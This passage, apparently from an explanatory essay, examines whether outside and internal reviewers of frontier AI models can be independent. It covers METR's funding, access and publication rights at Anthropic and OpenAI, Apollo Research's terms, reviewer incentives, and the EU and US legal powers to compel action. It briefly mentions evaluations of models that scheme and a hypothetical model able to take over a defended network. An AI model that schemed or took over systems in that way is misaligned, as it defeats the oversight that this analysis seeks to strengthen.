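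Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Factories audited under the new rules also cut their pollution.

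Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The checking would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because no instrument measures a model's true risk the way a probe in a chimney measures emissions. A second team could at least rerun a sample of a reviewer's tests.

The Gujarat auditors probably knew that many of their readings were false, but reviewers can also favour a client without realising it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which people played the auditor for either the buyer or the seller of a company. Both groups read the same information and privately estimated the company's true value, knowing that they would earn more for an accurate answer. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that were 30% higher on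 average than those of the buyers' auditors. They seem to have believed their own figures, so a bonus for accuracy could not remove the bias. If a developer paid Ruth, she might read an ambiguous log too kindly without noticing.

Financial incentives can also favour alarming conclusions. A firm that sells safeguards will earn more if its client's model looks dangerous. A charity whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after a frightening result than after a dull one.

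METR, a charity, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no compensation for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November study of Anthropic's research speed but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Tokens are worth money, and METR would have to replace them if a company took offence and stopped supplying them. METR receives tokens from several companies,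 so it depends less on any one of them. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

Some critics are more concerned about personal ties. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the New York Post, points out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who led the center, had shared a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The article also links METR's chief executive and several of its staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who founded two organisations close to the movement and now works at Anthropic.

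These ties are a reason to check METR's work for bias, but the bias could run either way. Friendship with Anthropic's leaders would make METR's conclusions more reassuring, while a shared belief that AI could be catastrophic would make them more alarming. The article doesn't identify any METR finding that was distorted by the ties. In November METR reached a more worrying conclusion about research speed than Anthropic had published in August. That is hard to explain by friendship, but a bias towards alarm might explain it.

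Outsiders could judge such suspicions better if they could see the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this, though METR described its methods without sharing its prompts or code.

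### A signature on unread reports

A reviewer may fail to check a developer's work even if the developer isn't paying them. BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod's safety case for Britain's Ministry of Defence, but the ministry hired another company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser, so QinetiQ had no need to please BAE.

In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official report on the accident, describes how the aircraft's safety case had been approved. At a meeting in 2004, BAE presented its work on the safety case as finished, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ sent someone who was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. It later signed off the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally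 lax and compliant".

As the client, the ministry favoured approval. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An adviser who wanted to keep the ministry happy had little reason to raise problems. If an AI company's customers or a government paid for safety reviews, they might also want a quick approval.

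A reviewer should state what she read as well as what she concluded. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review of Anthropic's misalignment argument as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal report. Readers could then give the review less weight than one based on months of inspection.

### Who controls access

Even without any threat from the developer, a reviewer who knows that the company will later decide whether to invite her back may drop a doubtful objection that she would otherwise have pressed. Too little access can also make reviewers more alarmed. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case criticised gaps that the company might have filled with documents it already had.

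Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, for the November study, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected but could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive access to them.

The embedded team that Anthropic announced on 15 October has broader access. Its six members can use internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do, but CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter more than access to internal systems, because outsiders rarely know which documents to ask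 for.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators receive | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions |
| Highest | Employee-like access | Similar to the middle tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and after the review Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. If Anthropic makes that decision after reading SecureBio's conclusions, SecureBio has an incentive to be agreeable. Anthropic could remove that incentive by promising the upgrade in advance, whatever the review concludes.

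Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These are good rules about money, but Anthropic still picks the evaluators.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments published by Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that big banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and would treat their findings as results from a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

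How much a small team can establish depends on the claim it is checking. Suppose a laboratory has 200 safety procedures and six people have time to examine 30 of them properly, picked at random. If ten procedures have a serious fault, the team has an 81% chance of finding at least one. If only one procedure is faulty, the chance is 15%. The team could therefore discover that a laboratory is generally careless, but could not show that it has no serious fault. It can improve its odds by starting with the procedures that matter most to the verdict.

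Confidentiality limits the help reviewers can get from colleagues. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about the most restricted unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. This makes leaks less likely but also means fewer people at METR can challenge a mistaken conclusion.

OpenAI has given embedded evaluators less access than Anthropic has. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to them, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether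 OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed, though it can set its own priorities within that run. Even if its verdict on the run is sound, readers may apply it too widely. If METR finds nothing alarming there, it will have learned little about OpenAI's other models.

### Who controls publication

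Anthropic has had different rights over METR's publications:

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the automated-research argument, spring | Veto the review or redact sensitive information | Nothing |
| Review of the misalignment argument, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Study of research speed, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
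| Work by the embedded team | Redact narrowly defined categories | Not yet known |

Despite the veto in spring, METR could still say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. METR called the process a pilot and wanted future reviews to have no veto. In May, it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on better terms. The report covered several developers, and they had no right to approve the publication as a whole.

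A developer's power to veto the publication of reviews can make a favourable review less informative, even if the veto is never used. Suppose that a review would be unfavourable 80% of the time if a model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were harmless, and that the developer would veto some unfavourable reviews but no favourable ones. If the reviewer reports her findings accurately, the veto doesn't change how informative a favourable review is. Such a review is 4.5 times as likely if the model is harmless (90% against 20%). But if she softens her findings to get them published, and so turns a quarter of her unfavourable reviews into favourable ones, a favourable review is only 2.3 times as likely if the model is harmless (92.5% against 40%).

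METR's right to announce a review lets outsiders notice if the review never appears. In the same example, without any softening, a veto is eight times as likely if the model is dangerous (40% against 5%). An outsider who put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to 47% if an announced review never appears, or raise it less if the review might only be late.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic's comments had led them to clarify their wording and improve their method in one place, but had not changed any of their conclusions. A developer's comments can make a review more accurate, so refusing them all would not make a reviewer more trustworthy, but readers need to know what changed in response to them.

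Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR set out its own terms, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. CNA reports that Anthropic announced the next day that it could not veto the embedded team's findings on risks, incidents or its practices. The company can still demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public without revealing what they cover.

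The November study was separate from that arrangement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

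Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat. That may be true, but outsiders deciding whether to revise their own views could see only part of the evidence. If he is right that the details could help other developers go faster, the evidence most worth hiding from competitors will often be the evidence that progress is dangerously fast. Even redactions made in good faith can then leave the public with an alarming conclusion and too little evidence to be convinced by it.

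Developers also control the wording of their own reports. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one main indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

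The private wording expressed uncertainty in both directions, but the public wording included only the reassuring side. Anthropic could have published its estimate with a range without revealing any trade secret.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models scheme, restricts what Apollo can report from conversations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi reports that three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI thought the conditions made it easy for the company to hide things.

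The rule could keep false rumours out of a report, but it most restricts claims that only an employee can support, such as a claim that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo may at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Who pays for a changed verdict

Suppose Ruth and Nadia both think there is a 40% chance that Merlin can take over a defended network, and each must recommend release or delay. Nadia works for a government, and missing a real danger would be nine times as bad for her as a false alarm, so she will recommend delay whenever the chance is above 10%. Ruth works for the company, where a false alarm would be nine times as bad for her as a missed danger, so she will recommend delay only if the chance is above 90%. Nadia therefore recommends delay and Ruth recommends release, even though they agree on the chance. If new evidence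 raises their estimate to 60%, neither will change her recommendation, although both should be more worried.

Many internal reviewers are in a position like Ruth's. They may own shares in the company, and their colleagues have worked for months on the model they want to delay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when METR published its November study, according to ETV Bharat, so a worse verdict could have been unusually expensive. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warning in 2024 that without hard constraints a company can easily use "motivated reasoning" to justify cutting its tests short to stay in the race.

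OpenAI fired three researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Nadia's position favours alarm. If she approves a model that later causes a disaster, everyone will know whom to blame, but if she delays a harmless one, few people will notice the lost benefits. Outside reviewers can be in a similar position, since they lose little from a delay, though they risk their reputation if they repeatedly warn of dangers that never appear. Government reviewers may also face pressure to reassure, especially if ministers want AI companies to invest in their country.

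Making reviewers answer for their verdicts doesn't always improve their judgement. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on this. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and how people reached their judgements, rather than about a particular result. People who learned they would be held accountable only after committing to a view tended to defend it. When people knew what the audience wanted to hear, they often moved towards it.

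In *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), business students chose which of two beers a brewery should promote and then learned that their choice had sold badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they made their next decision put less additional money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the decision's outcome. Judging students on outcomes gave them a reason to hope that their original choice would still succeed.

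An AI company could apply these findings by telling Ruth, before she sees any evidence, that people outside her chain of command will later examine how she weighed it. Those reviewers should credit her for a well-reasoned change of verdict. If her bonus depends on whether Merlin ships on time, she will know which verdict her audience wants. Judging her by whether Merlin causes harm would work little better, because a dangerous model can go a year without causing any. Judging her process could also fail, since she might learn to produce careful-looking records for a verdict she had already chosen.

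### Who can compel a revision

None of the evaluators that Anthropic or OpenAI has invited can make the company change its conclusion or delay a model. They can publish their disagreement and hope that customers, employees, investors or regulators will respond. An internal team can see more and object earlier, but executives can overrule it. Six American companies promised in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

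Government institutes have a similar weakness unless a law gives them powers. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models and advise ministers, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a company such as Anthropic to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even if the company's own reviewers don't believe the model is dangerous. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers to enforce the rules for such models date from August 2026.

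California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. The possible penalty gives a developer a reason to correct a conclusion it knows is false. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, because vague commitments are easier to meet.

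Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large AI developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors. But the auditors in Gujarat already needed official approval, and most of their false readings disappeared only when somebody other than the audited companies chose them, paid them and checked their work.

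An auditor's power under any such law depends on what happens after an unfavorable audit. If the developer only has to file the report, the auditor has a legal right to inspect the model but no more power over it than METR has. If the developer can't release the model until the developer has answered the auditor's objections, the auditor can force a new review. Developers would then have a strong reason to want a friendly auditor, so the right to choose the auditor would matter even more.

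| Reviewer | Can it publish without the developer's consent? | Can it make the developer act? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | No | No, executives decide |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | No |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Yes, apart from redactions | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, apart from redactions and unconfirmed statements by staff | No |
| Academics using public documents | Yes | No |
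| UK AI Security Institute | Depends on the terms of access | No |
| European Commission | Yes, subject to rules on trade secrets | Yes |

The reviewers who see the most evidence rarely have the power to act on it. METR advises the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, but that role doesn't entitle it to share what it learned in confidence at Anthropic. Legislators could require developers to let evaluators show redacted evidence to a regulator in private. The regulator could then check whether the evidence supported the evaluators' conclusions, without exposing trade secrets to competitors.
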